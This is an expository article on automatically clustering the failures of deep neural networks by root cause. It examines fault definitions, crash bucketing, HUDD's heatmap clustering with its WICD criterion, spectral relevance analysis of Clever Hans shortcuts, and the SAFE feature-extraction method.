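# Clustering the failures of deep-learning systems by root cause

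## What a failure, a fault and a root cause are in a neural network

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, using examples with known answers. The trained network usually gets some answers wrong on new inputs, and many of these wrong answers may come from the same shortcoming. Failure clustering methods automatically group wrong answers, in the hope that each group has one cause that an engineer can recognise and repair. The idea comes from software testing, where many crash reports can come from the same bug. Much of the work applying it to neural networks dates from 2020 onwards.

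IEE, which supplies sensing systems to car makers, was developing a system that works out where a driver is looking. It includes a network that sorts eye images into eight gaze directions. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) trained such a network on 61,063 simulated eye images and tested it on 132,630 more. It classified almost 96% of the test images correctly and failed on 5,371. At a minute per image, an engineer would need about 90 hours to look at the 5,371 failures.

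Two safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, require manufacturers to identify situations in which a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures, such as a second type of sensor. A good average score does not meet this requirement. Under ISO/PAS 21448, engineers may set a target for accuracy, but they remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from their test set. The main concern is rare conditions, where failures barely change the average. For example, the eye simulator in this case draws the horizontal angle of the head evenly from a range of 60 degrees, so few images show a head turned all the way to one side. One eye is barely visible in those images, and the network may well misjudge the gaze.

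Fahmy and colleagues' method compares failures by the network's internal activity. It sorted the 5,371 failures into 16 groups, so an engineer who looks at five images from each group inspects 80 images, or 1.49% of the total. It is much harder to say whether the 16 groups correspond to 16 separate problems with the network, partly because it is unclear what counts as a problem with a network.

### Failures and faults in ordinary software

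A failure is a wrong or unsafe output on one input or in one scenario, and the input that triggers it is a failure-inducing input. A fault, or defect, is a flaw in the system that makes a set of inputs fail. A root cause is a source of failures whose removal would eliminate or reduce them.

In an example from Fahmy and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of a female doctor "nurse", which is a failure. The network mislabels most female doctors this way because its training set had a severe gender imbalance, which is the root cause. The fault is whatever in the learned weights links these women's appearance to the label "nurse". An engineer who looks through the failures sees only doctors with long hair. Long hair is a failure scenario, a describable condition under which the system fails, and a group of similar images can show it. The engineer has to infer the imbalance in the training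 set.

Many writers use "fault" and "root cause" to mean the same thing. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024), for example, defines a fault as the root cause of a failure. This does little harm in ordinary code, where both are usually in the same few lines. Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili point out in *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures* that, even in ordinary code, a failure is an event that anyone can observe and check, while a fault is someone's hypothesis about what caused it.

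With code, though, a programmer can test the hypothesis by changing the suspect lines and running the program again. If one small change stops two crashes, they very probably came from the same bug. Kotheimer and Le Goues helped turn this test into a method, Semantic Crash Bucketing, which changes the program and assigns each crash to a bug according to the effect of the change. Grouping methods that take less computation can then be checked against these assignments.

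Programmers need less laborious methods because of fuzzers, tools that run a program on random or mutated inputs and keep the ones that crash it. A fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing inputs from a handful of bugs. Grouping these crashes by where they happen is simple but can miscount the bugs. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In the first, a single bug in PHP leaves a pointer with an illegal address. The program then crashes at any of three places, depending on a format field in the input, so the bug can look like three. In the second, two bugs in different functions both crash at a call to the same memory-copying routine and can look like one bug.

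According to Jiang and colleagues, counting bugs by stack hash, a fingerprint of the last few function calls before the crash, inflates the count by one to two orders of magnitude. Counting by coverage profile, which records the steps the program took on its way to the crash, inflates it by two to three. Their tool, Igor, first trims each crashing run to a shorter one that still crashes, to remove irrelevant activity, and then groups the trimmed runs by the similarity of their paths through the code. It sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 known bugs into 48 groups, while rival methods gave counts at least ten times larger. A total close to the true number does not prove that the groups are right, since a group that merges two bugs can offset a bug that the tool has split. The team could compare the counts with the true number only because it had source code and patches, and spent about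 30 working days labelling crashes by hand.

In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert crash reports into lists of numbers, then grouped these. The method outperformed hand-written comparison rules on more than 300,000 crashing inputs with 50 known labels. Deciding whether two crashes share a defect still takes manual analysis of the execution paths and source code, which is impractical for every find. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, so counts crash signatures, each made of a fault class and up to three function names.

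Related work groups failed tests in programs with several faults in order to locate those faults. A common technique ranks program statements by how strongly they are associated with failing tests. It works badly when the failures have different causes. If 5 of 20 failing tests come from one fault, the other 15 push the ranking towards other statements. *A Comprehensive Empirical Investigation on Failure Clustering in Parallel Debugging* (2022) describes the ideal group as one in which all the failures come from the same fault. It also allows for a failed test with more than one root cause, which a method that puts each failure in exactly one group cannot represent. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reviews experiments by DiGiuseppe and Jones, in which they found that grouping works less well when the presence of several faults changes how the failures look.

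### Three definitions for a trained network

When a trained network misbehaves, there may be no faulty line of code to change. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, observe that the code that builds a network may have no bugs and the network can still misbehave, because someone misconfigured the training or chose an unrepresentative training set. They analysed 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' forum, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Of the 92 most specific kinds of fault in their final list, 27 came only from the interviews, so many faults leave little trace in the places where programmers normally report bugs.

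Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer is evidence of a fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, hold that a misprediction implies a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that some failures need not indicate a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. The gaze network makes the second view plausible. Its class "top centre" begins at a gaze angle of 67.5 degrees. If it puts an eye at 68 degrees in the neighbouring class, one could call the error a defect or a consequence of dividing a continuous angle into eight classes.

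Researchers who do speak of faults in networks have worked with three definitions.

Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of failures whose removal makes those failures disappear or become fewer. This definition is the closest to the programmer's test and has the same advantage, that it can in principle be applied. Applying it requires a way to remove one source at a time.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks. To estimate how many distinct causes a set of mispredictions has, they group similar mispredictions and count each group as one fault. Some correction for redundancy is necessary. A test set with many nearly identical failures can have a higher error rate than one with fewer failures spread over very different inputs, but a tester would probably learn more from the second. They present their correction as an approximation.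 It cannot be used to check whether clusters match faults, because it defines each cluster as one fault. In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) describe the step from cluster to fault as an assumption.

The third definition, from Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, is that a fault exists when a network's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error in development or training. Such a fault has an origin independent of any clustering, so it would make an excellent standard of comparison, but suitable examples are scarce. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 314 faults from five public collections, checking whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 58 faults passed every check.

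The definitions can give different counts of root causes for the same failures. Fahmy and colleagues illustrate five of their groups of eye images and trace them to three causes: an incomplete training set, an incomplete list of output classes, and limited control over the simulator.

| Group | What the images share | Shortcoming | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely face position, pupil barely visible | Limited control of the simulator | Improve the simulator |
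| 2 | Closed eye, pupil barely visible | No output class for a closed eye | Add a class |
| 3 and 4 | Gaze angle close to a boundary between classes | Training set incomplete | Retrain with more such images |
| 5 | Eye looking at the middle centre | No output class for that direction | Add a class |

If each cluster is a fault, there are five faults. If a fault is a removable source of failures, there might be four, since more images of borderline angles could fix groups 3 and 4 together. If a fault is a human error, there could be three, because both missing classes trace back to one poorly chosen list of classes, or two if the simulator's limits are nobody's mistake. Each of these counts is reasonable. Groups 1 and 2 also show that failures that look alike can need different fixes. The pupil is barely visible in both, but one needs a better simulator and the other needs a new output class.

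### What "N faults" could mean

Counting is slippery in ordinary programs as well. Jaoua, Frias and Mili (2014), in *On Faults and Faulty Programs*, give a very small example. A program should read a number, square it, and return the remainder after division by 5. Instead of squaring the number it doubles it. For the input 3 it returns 1, where the right answer is 4. (For the input 2 it happens to be right.)

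The natural repair replaces the doubling with squaring. A programmer could instead keep the doubling and change the next statement to halve the number, square it and then take the remainder. A third repair keeps the doubling, adds a statement that squares the result, and changes the final statement to divide by four before taking the remainder. All three versions behave correctly, but the first two each change one statement, in different places, and the third needs two edits. Jaoua and colleagues ask whether a failure that can be fixed by changing either one statement or two counts as one fault or two, a question that can't be settled by looking at the failures.

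*Quantifying Faultiness* (2021) objects on these grounds to a common kind of experiment, in which researchers plant N small changes in a program and then say it has N faults. Its test case is tcas, a standard benchmark program, with eight planted changes. It concludes that planting eight changes does not mean tcas has eight faults, and that "this program has N faults" means nothing until one specifies five parameters. Before that, it argues, one has to define both a fault and a unitary fault, which is a fault that counts as one.

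Ayad and colleagues report three separate measures, which a single number tends to obscure. Fault density is the number of faults in the program. Fault multiplicity is the number of code changes that make up one unitary fault. Fault depth is the smallest number of repairs that separates the program from correctness. Density and depth can differ because repairs interact. After a programmer repairs one of N faults, the number left may not be N − 1, because it depends on which fault the programmer repaired and how.

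The claim is even looser for a network, because depth assumes that some number of repairs would produce a correct version, and nobody expects one for most image classifiers. "This network has 16 faults" is meaningful only if one specifies at least which inputs the count covers, what kind of change to the network or its training counts as a repair, and how large an improvement counts as success. Clustering can still be useful, but it takes further argument to treat the number of clusters as a number of faults.

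### Representation, distance and clustering

Grouping failures automatically requires a representation, a distance and a clustering algorithm. The representation describes each failure as a list of numbers. The distance measures how far apart two of these lists are. The clustering algorithm uses the distances to group the failures, and it is unsupervised, meaning that it works without examples of the correct grouping.

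Suppose an engineer describes seven failing eye images by two numbers from 0 to 10, the first for how open the eye is and the second for how bright the picture is. Images a, b and c get (1, 8), (2, 8) and (1, 7): nearly closed eyes in bright pictures. Images d, e and f get (8, 2), (9, 2) and (8, 3): wide-open eyes in dark ones. Image g gets (5, 5). With the ordinary straight-line distance, a and b are 1 apart, while a and d are

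√((1 − 8)² + (8 − 2)²) = √85 ≈ 9.2

apart. Now take a simple rule: link any two failures closer than some cut-off, and call everything that hangs together a cluster. With a cut-off of 2 there are two clusters of three, and g is left over. Many algorithms would report g as a noise point, a failure outside every cluster. With a cut-off of 4, g joins the dark images, because it is 3.6 from f. With a cut-off of 5 it also links to b, at 4.2, and all seven failures form a single cluster. The images are the same throughout. Only the cut-off has changed.

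The representation matters at least as much. If the engineer had recorded only the angle of the head, a and d might have been neighbours. No algorithm can detect a cause that doesn't affect the chosen numbers.

Real representations are much longer. In GPTrace, the language model returns 3,072 numbers for each piece of text. Herter and colleagues keep only the first 64, because clustering algorithms work poorly on very long lists. Work on neural networks often includes a similar step, called dimensionality reduction. Below, a pipeline means one combination of representation, dimensionality reduction and clustering algorithm. A root-cause cluster is a group of failures that a pipeline puts together as having one likely root cause.

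### From "these look alike" to "these have one cause"

A pipeline delivers groups of failures that are similar in some respect. To read them as separate faults, one has to accept four further claims:

- Premise A: failures with one cause lie close together.
- Premise B: failures that lie close together have one cause.
- Premise C: the algorithm draws its boundaries where causes change, so that clusters can be counted as faults.
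- Premise D: each cause can be removed without removing the others.

Neither A nor B implies the other, though writers often move between them without comment. Fahmy and colleagues start from a version of A, the intuition that inputs with the same root cause should produce similar patterns of relevance inside the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues rely on B when they assume that similar mispredictions in one cluster happen for similar reasons. If a representation gave every failure identical numbers, A would hold, but B would fail because failures with different causes would also lie together. If it placed every failure far from every other, B would hold because no two failures would be close enough to contradict it, but A would fail for any cause behind more than one failure. The crash examples also show the difference. When crash location is the representation, the PHP bug that crashes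 in three places violates A, and the two bugs that crash at the same memory-copying call violate B.

The harm done when premise A or B fails depends on what the clusters are for. An engineer who wants an overview of the unsafe conditions doesn't need A. If one cause turns up in three clusters, the engineer reviews some redundant images. A failure of B is more dangerous, because a rare hazard can be hidden in a large cluster of harmless cases, and a sample of five images will probably miss it. A tester who wants to count faults needs A, B and C.

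C is about where one cluster stops and the next begins. Even in a representation that arranges failures by cause, somebody has to choose the cut-off or its equivalent, and the usual criteria for that choice are based on the shape of the data. GPTrace, for example, tries many cut-offs, keeps the groupings that score well on compactness and stability, and picks the one with the fewest clusters. Herter and colleagues prefer few clusters because each extra one makes work for a person, and because a bug hidden by merging clusters is likely to resurface in the next round of fuzzing and fixing. That is sensible for crashes, but it means the final count partly reflects a judgement about labour. The same preference would be harder to defend in a safety analysis of a car, because a hidden fault may not resurface until the car is on the road.

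D concerns repair, and the analogy with code supports it less than the other premises. A programmer can often correct one function without changing the rest of the file. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for many inputs at once, so training on new pictures of closed eyes might also improve its answers on dark pictures, or make them worse. If that happens, two clusters may show conditions that any engineer would describe differently, but they would not count as two root causes under the definition by removal if neither could be removed separately. Each cluster could still be worth inspecting.

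## Similarity inside the network: heatmaps and activations

The fault in a trained network lies in its weights, so a natural way to compare two failures is to compare what the network computed in each case. The argument for premise B is that if the same neurons drove both wrong outputs, the same badly trained weights were probably responsible. The argument for premise A is that a flaw sits in particular connections, so the failures it causes should involve the neurons those connections join. Igor groups crashes by their paths through the code for a similar reason. But a program executes some lines and skips others, whereas a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Each neuron's contribution to the output does vary, so a clustering method needs a way to measure it.

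Fahmy and colleagues based HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) on such a measure. HUDD is the method that sorted the 5,371 gaze failures into 16 groups. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), a short paper on the software, describes the method's clusters as images "whose results are due to common subsets of DNN neurons". HUDD measures contribution with a heatmap, a matrix with one number per neuron or pixel. Most heatmaps cover the pixels of the input image. HUDD also makes one for each internal layer, because its designers expect internal layers to ignore irrelevant detail such as the background.

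### Layer-wise relevance propagation

HUDD computes its heatmaps with an existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. The network first processes the image in the normal way, and the software records each neuron's activation, the value that the neuron passes on. The technique then takes the score of the class that the network chose, calls that score relevance, and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time:

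R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j ) · R_j

Here i is a neuron in the lower layer, j is a neuron that it feeds, and z_ij is the contribution of i to j. The fraction is i's share of the total contribution to j. The shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

The definition of a contribution varies between versions of the technique. For an ordinary fully connected layer, HUDD multiplies the activation of neuron i by the weight of its connection to neuron j, and treats negative weights as zero.

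Suppose three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 4 feed the output "top centre" through weights of 3, 2 and −1. They contribute 6, 2 and −4, so the score is 4. HUDD's rule drops the −4 and divides the score between the other two neurons in the ratio 6 to 2, which gives the heatmap (3, 1, 0). A rule that kept negative contributions would give (6, 2, −4), which also adds up to 4. HUDD's heatmap gives the third neuron 0, even though it is the most active of the three and lowered the wrong answer's score. If the network failed because the third neuron didn't lower that score enough, the heatmap doesn't show the cause.

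### From heatmaps to clusters

Relevance values have different ranges in different layers, so HUDD rescales them to make layers comparable. For each layer, it finds the smallest and largest values across all the failures' heatmaps, subtracts the smallest from every entry, and divides by the difference between the two, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change which failures are neighbours within a layer, because it shifts and scales all of that layer's heatmaps by the same amounts.

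HUDD next calculates the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between every pair of heatmaps, about 14.4 million distances per layer for the gaze failures. It passes these distances to hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with each failure in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one remains. HUDD chooses the merges by Ward linkage, which picks the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of the squared distances between failures and their cluster centres.

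For example, four failures might have the rescaled heatmaps p = (1, 0), q = (0.8, 0), r = (0, 0.6) and s = (0, 1) in a layer of two neurons. The distance from p to q is 0.2 and from r to s is 0.4, while every other pair is at least 1 apart. Ward linkage first merges p with q, which increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.02, then r with s, which increases it by 0.08. Joining the two pairs would increase it by 1.45, so two clusters seem right.

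On real data the right number is less obvious. HUDD relies on the weighted intra-cluster distance, or WICD. For k clusters containing n failures in all, it is

WICD = (1/k) · Σ_j ( |C_j| / n ) · ICD(C_j)

where |C_j| is the number of failures in cluster j and ICD(C_j) is the average distance between two of its members. The toy example gives these values:

| Number of clusters | Weighted average of the intra-cluster distances | WICD, after division by the number of clusters |
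|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The curve drops steeply and then flattens. The knee-point method finds the bend, which is the point farthest from a straight line between the two ends of the curve. Here that is two clusters. (HUDD applies the method to the slope of the curve, which needs more than four points.) HUDD chooses the number of clusters for each layer this way, then keeps only the layer with the lowest WICD.

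The formula divides the sum by k even though the weights |C_j|/n already add up to one, which makes the sum a complete weighted average. The extra division rewards a layer simply for having more clusters. If one layer gives 10 clusters with an average internal distance of 0.30, and another gives 20 clusters with an average of 0.50, their scores are 0.030 and 0.025. HUDD would choose the second layer, although its clusters are looser. Fahmy and colleagues correctly explain that the size weights penalize large, loose clusters, but that doesn't justify the division by k. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) print the same formula in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*.

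The division also affects the number of clusters chosen within a layer. Even if splitting clusters never made them tighter, WICD would fall in proportion to 1/k, and that curve has a knee. If the software tries every number of clusters from 1 to K, the knee comes at √K, which is 10 for K = 100 and 20 for K = 400. Looking for the knee in the slope instead moves it, but its position still depends on K. A knee is therefore weak evidence for premise C, because the formula can produce one without any real boundary in the data.

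Layer size also affects WICD. In AlexNet, the architecture of the gaze network, a heatmap of the eighth layer has 169 × 256 entries and one of the tenth has 4,096. If entries lie between 0 and 1, the greatest possible distance between two heatmaps is 208 for the eighth layer and 64 for the tenth. Other things equal, HUDD therefore tends to select small layers with many clusters. This doesn't make its clusters wrong, but the clustering with the lowest WICD isn't necessarily the most cohesive.

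### Two hard cases among the gaze failures

HUDD can group failures that share a cause even when the network's wrong answers differ. One of its clusters contains images of eyes looking at the middle centre, a direction missing from the gaze network's list of classes. The network labelled some of these images "top centre" and others "top left". HUDD grouped them together even though relevance propagation starts from a different output neuron for each label.

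The opposite case involves a second cluster, in which the gaze is close to the boundary between "top centre" and "top right". Both clusters contain images that the network wrongly labelled "top centre", but for different reasons. Sorting the failures only by wrong answer would have mixed the two clusters together.

These examples fit premises A and B well, though Fahmy and colleagues chose them as illustrations and worked out the causes by looking at the images. Eyes that look straight ahead also resemble each other, so a method that compared the images without using the network might have found the same group.

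### The check against simulator parameters

For a more systematic test, Fahmy and colleagues turned to the simulators that had produced many of their images. A simulator records the settings behind each picture, such as the angle of the head or the strength of the light. If the members of a cluster have something in common, at least one setting should vary less inside the cluster than among the failures as a whole. The measure is

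variance reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster ÷ variance across all failures)

so a value of 0.5 means that the variance has halved. The team ran HUDD on six networks, four of which used simulated images.

| Network's task | Failures | Clusters | Clusters with a setting whose variance at least halves | Clusters that match an "unsafe value" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 100% | 13 of 15 |
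| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 57% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 100% | 15 of 17 |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 96% | Not assessed |
| Eyeglasses (real photographs) | 838 | 14 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Traffic signs (real photographs) | 2,317 | 20 | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The paper lists 16 clusters for gaze direction but reports the last check for only 15. The 71 clusters for face landmarks come from seven separate runs, one for each part of the face, so the researchers set some of that grouping in advance. The other networks each have between 14 and 20 clusters, although the number of failures differs tenfold. The networks may really have similar numbers of problems, or the bend in the WICD curve may tend to fall in that range.

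The variance result shows that the gaze clusters are not arbitrary. A random sample of 300 gaze failures, roughly the average size of a gaze cluster, would almost never halve the variance of any quantity. The result is weaker evidence for small clusters. The face landmark clusters have 22 members on average, and the researchers checked 54 coordinates for each. In a random group of 22, a normally distributed quantity has about a 3% chance of losing at least half its variance. If the 54 coordinates were independent, nearly four in five random groups would show such a drop in at least one of them. Landmark coordinates move together, so the true figure is lower, but it would have been worth measuring.

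A bigger difficulty is that a shared setting need not be a cause. If HUDD grouped images with the same head angle, the cluster would pass the check even if head angle had no bearing on the error. The gaze network is especially prone to this because its correct labels are ranges of gaze angle, so grouping images by label alone would produce low variance in that angle. The check does not compare HUDD's clusters with groups formed that way.

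Fahmy and colleagues added a stricter test to address causes. They used domain knowledge to list parameter values at which they expected each network to fail, such as the boundaries between gaze classes, a head turned all the way to one side, or a pupil mostly under the eyelid. A cluster passed if the variance of one of these parameters fell by at least half and the parameter's average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value. They left out the face landmark network because they could not draw up a list for it.

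For gaze angle, the definition of "close" is loose. The boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close if it is within a quarter of that interval from either one, so half of all possible angles qualify. Among failures the proportion is much higher. Attaoui and colleagues later applied the same rule to individual images, using a slightly different set of gaze failures, and their counts for the eight boundaries add up to 4,766 of 4,937 failures, or about 97%. Almost any group with a narrow range of gaze angles will therefore have an average close to a boundary. The 13 matches out of 15 show that HUDD separates failures by angle, but not whether it separates them by cause.

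In one gaze cluster that failed the test, the eyes are abnormally wide open, but the relevant variance fell by 44%, just short of the threshold. Several failed clusters from the drowsiness network show thin, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator cannot set. Two failed head-pose clusters consist of faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in grey images and never appeared in training. Nobody had put teeth on the list, so HUDD may have found a cause that its designers had not anticipated. However, the team found a plausible explanation for every failed cluster and counted these explanations in the method's favour, which makes the test hard to fail.

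The abstract of the HUDD paper says that the method identified all the distinct root causes. The check can't show that it found all of them, because nobody had a complete list. Attaoui and colleagues, three of whom wrote the HUDD tool paper, concede that they cannot know every failure scenario already present in these networks, so they compare methods on causes they planted themselves instead. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) also covers SEDE, a tool that uses a simulator to describe the unsafe conditions explicitly.

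### Clustering heatmaps of every prediction

Clustering heatmaps predates HUDD. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) clustered heatmaps of both correct and incorrect predictions. They wanted to find classifiers that reach correct answers for bad reasons, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

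Spectral relevance analysis computes a pixel heatmap for each image by relevance propagation and shrinks all the heatmaps to one small size. It then links similar heatmaps in a graph and calculates eigenvalues from the strengths of the links. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, k eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links join the pieces, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. This jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are. A person then inspects the clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score that ranks clusters and classes by how well separated they are, so that the person knows where to look first.

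The analysis produced four clusters when applied to a classifier's predictions for photographs of horses. The classifier was of an older type, not a neural network. The relevant pixels belonged to a horse and rider in one cluster, and to wooden hurdles and similar surroundings in another. The other two clusters both centred on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's response weakened greatly. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

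This is stronger evidence of a cause than HUDD's simulator check, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the output changed. The method also revealed a problem they had missed when examining heatmaps by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of the picture to make it square, and using a different kind of padding strongly affected its output.

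The horse clusters also contain a counterexample to premise A. The tag is a single cause, but it produces two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, probably because it lands on different pixels once the heatmaps are resized to the same shape. Comparing internal layers, as HUDD does, may reduce this problem, since deeper layers depend less on exact position.

A recent test gave less encouraging results. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained small image networks on data containing a known shortcut, such as a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. They then used spectral relevance analysis to work out which version of the shortcut each image had. Most of the nine datasets had 1,000 images, and in most of these the rarest combinations of class and shortcut had only 10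 images each.

When the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, the recovered labels were almost perfect. For the watermark, the method put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only a fifth belonged there. For the most complex shortcut, the apparent gender of a face in a task about hair colour, the method produced no usable labels and often grouped the faces by background colour instead. In all, Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for both classes in five of the nine datasets.

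Even these successes required the researchers to outline clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic methods, including agglomerative clustering, almost never gave usable groups. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated the result. The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, and layers near the output worked best for the other shortcuts. HUDD automatically chooses its layer by compactness, but it isn't clear that the most compact layer is the one that separates causes.

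HUDD's task is easier in one respect because it clusters only failures, and a condition that is rare in the whole dataset can be common among the failures. In one of the brightness datasets, the network got nearly all the rare combinations wrong and nearly everything else right. The failures would therefore have consisted almost entirely of images with those rare combinations, which the full analysis had to pick out from hundreds of others.

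### Whether a heatmap records what drove the output

The argument for clustering heatmaps depends on relevance propagation correctly identifying the neurons behind an answer. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this for the positive-only rule, which HUDD uses in fully connected layers.

Under this rule, each step backwards multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. After many steps, the relevance therefore has nearly the same pattern whatever its starting values at the output, and only its overall strength differs. In a 16-layer network, the heatmaps explaining why a picture might be a Persian cat and why it might be a King Charles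 spaniel were almost identical.

The effect grows with the number of layers between the output and the heatmap, so it should be mild for a layer close to the output. HUDD's classifiers are also shallower than the 16-layer network in the cat and spaniel example. Still, HUDD may have grouped eyes with different wrong labels in the "middle centre" cluster because its heatmaps barely depend on which label the network chose. The grouping would still be useful, but it would be evidence that the images activated similar neurons, not that those neurons caused the errors.

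Heatmaps can also change with the way a network is built, even when its outputs stay the same. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but the positive-only rule moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image unconnected to the output. The two versions make the same errors for what anyone would call the same reasons, yet a clustering method could group them differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that relevance propagation under some rules can give relevance to a feature with no effect on the output. It also reports that using different rules for different layers gives more faithful heatmaps than any single rule.

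One response is to cluster the activations instead of relevance. In the three-neuron example, the activations are (2, 1, 4), so the representation again includes the neuron that pushed against the wrong answer. But activations also include neurons with no influence on the answer. Neurons that respond to the background might place two pictures with the same background close together even if the network got them wrong for unrelated reasons, which would violate premise B.

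There seems to be little evidence on how well clusters of raw activations match causes. Fahmy and colleagues mention a method by Chen and colleagues that clusters activations to choose a small set of test images for labelling, and suggest trying its combination of algorithms in HUDD. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) treats activations from several depths of a network (five for the common ResNet-50 architecture) as a sequence, and uses them to train a detector that predicts whether an answer is wrong. This doesn't show whether activations can distinguish one kind of failure from another, because a detector could separate failures from correct answers perfectly even if every cause affected the activations in the same way.

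### Causes that affect every pixel

Another objection, from Attaoui and colleagues, is that a heatmap locates the pixels or neurons that contributed to an answer, whereas blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture. If two blurred photographs of faces also have shadows, one over the mouth and the other over the eyes, the network may respond to different regions in each. The heatmaps would then differ and the photographs would end up in different clusters, although blur caused both failures. The researchers think this probably explains why heatmap-based clusters were less pure in their tests with planted causes.

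Clustering heatmaps can detect some causes that cover the whole image. In Delzer and Bender's brightness datasets, the background fills most of the picture, and clustering on relevance in an intermediate layer recovered its brightness almost perfectly. An internal layer can have neurons that respond to brightness anywhere in the image, and a heatmap of that layer can register them. Results were worse for a faint colour cast in microscope images from two hospitals. In a class divided equally between the hospitals, the method sorted the images into two groups. About 71% of one group and 65% of the other came from the right hospital, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

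The brightness result doesn't fully answer the objection, however, because brightness and blur cause failures in different ways. The network in the brightness test had learned to use the background's brightness as evidence for its answer, so the background received relevance. Blur removes the detail that would have led to the right answer, and is usually not itself evidence for any answer. Relevance propagation divides up the score that the network produced, and missing detail contributes nothing to that score. The heatmap therefore shows whatever the network relied on instead, which can differ from one blurred picture to the next.

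If so, premise A should fail predictably. One cause would be spread over several clusters, and only someone looking at the pictures themselves would think to combine them.

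## Similarity of appearance: features from a separate network

If blur makes a network rely on different neurons in different pictures, an engineer can compare the pictures themselves instead of the neurons. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a method, SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which takes only the failing images as input and does not inspect the network under test.

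The team, which includes HUDD's designers, made the change partly because relevance propagation needs different formulas for different types of layer, so an engineer has to extend the software for each new architecture. A company that buys a finished network may also be unable to modify it. The team suspected, too, that HUDD's distances were noisy, because only a few neurons in a layer may matter to a given error, while thousands of tiny differences among the others add up.

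### From an image to 256 numbers

SAFE shrinks each failing image to 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through VGG-16, a network that other researchers trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object using ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. SAFE discards the network's classification and keeps the numbers produced by a late layer, called features. Reusing a trained network for a new task is known as transfer learning. It works because edges, textures and shapes are useful for many visual tasks, so two images with similar features usually look alike to a person. But a condition that was irrelevant to classifying ImageNet photographs, such as a few degrees of gaze angle, may barely change the features.

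The 2022 paper gives the number of features as 512, while *SAFE*, a short paper on the software (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), gives it as 4,096. Both versions reduce the features to 256 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the failures differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It keeps the first few directions and drops the rest, so it can lose small differences even when they are important. If the failures vary greatly in lighting and only slightly in how far the eyelid covers the pupil, a severe reduction keeps the differences in lighting and loses those in eyelid position. SAFE's reduction is mild. The team tried powers of two up to 256 and got the best clusters with 256, so keeping more numbers might have worked better.

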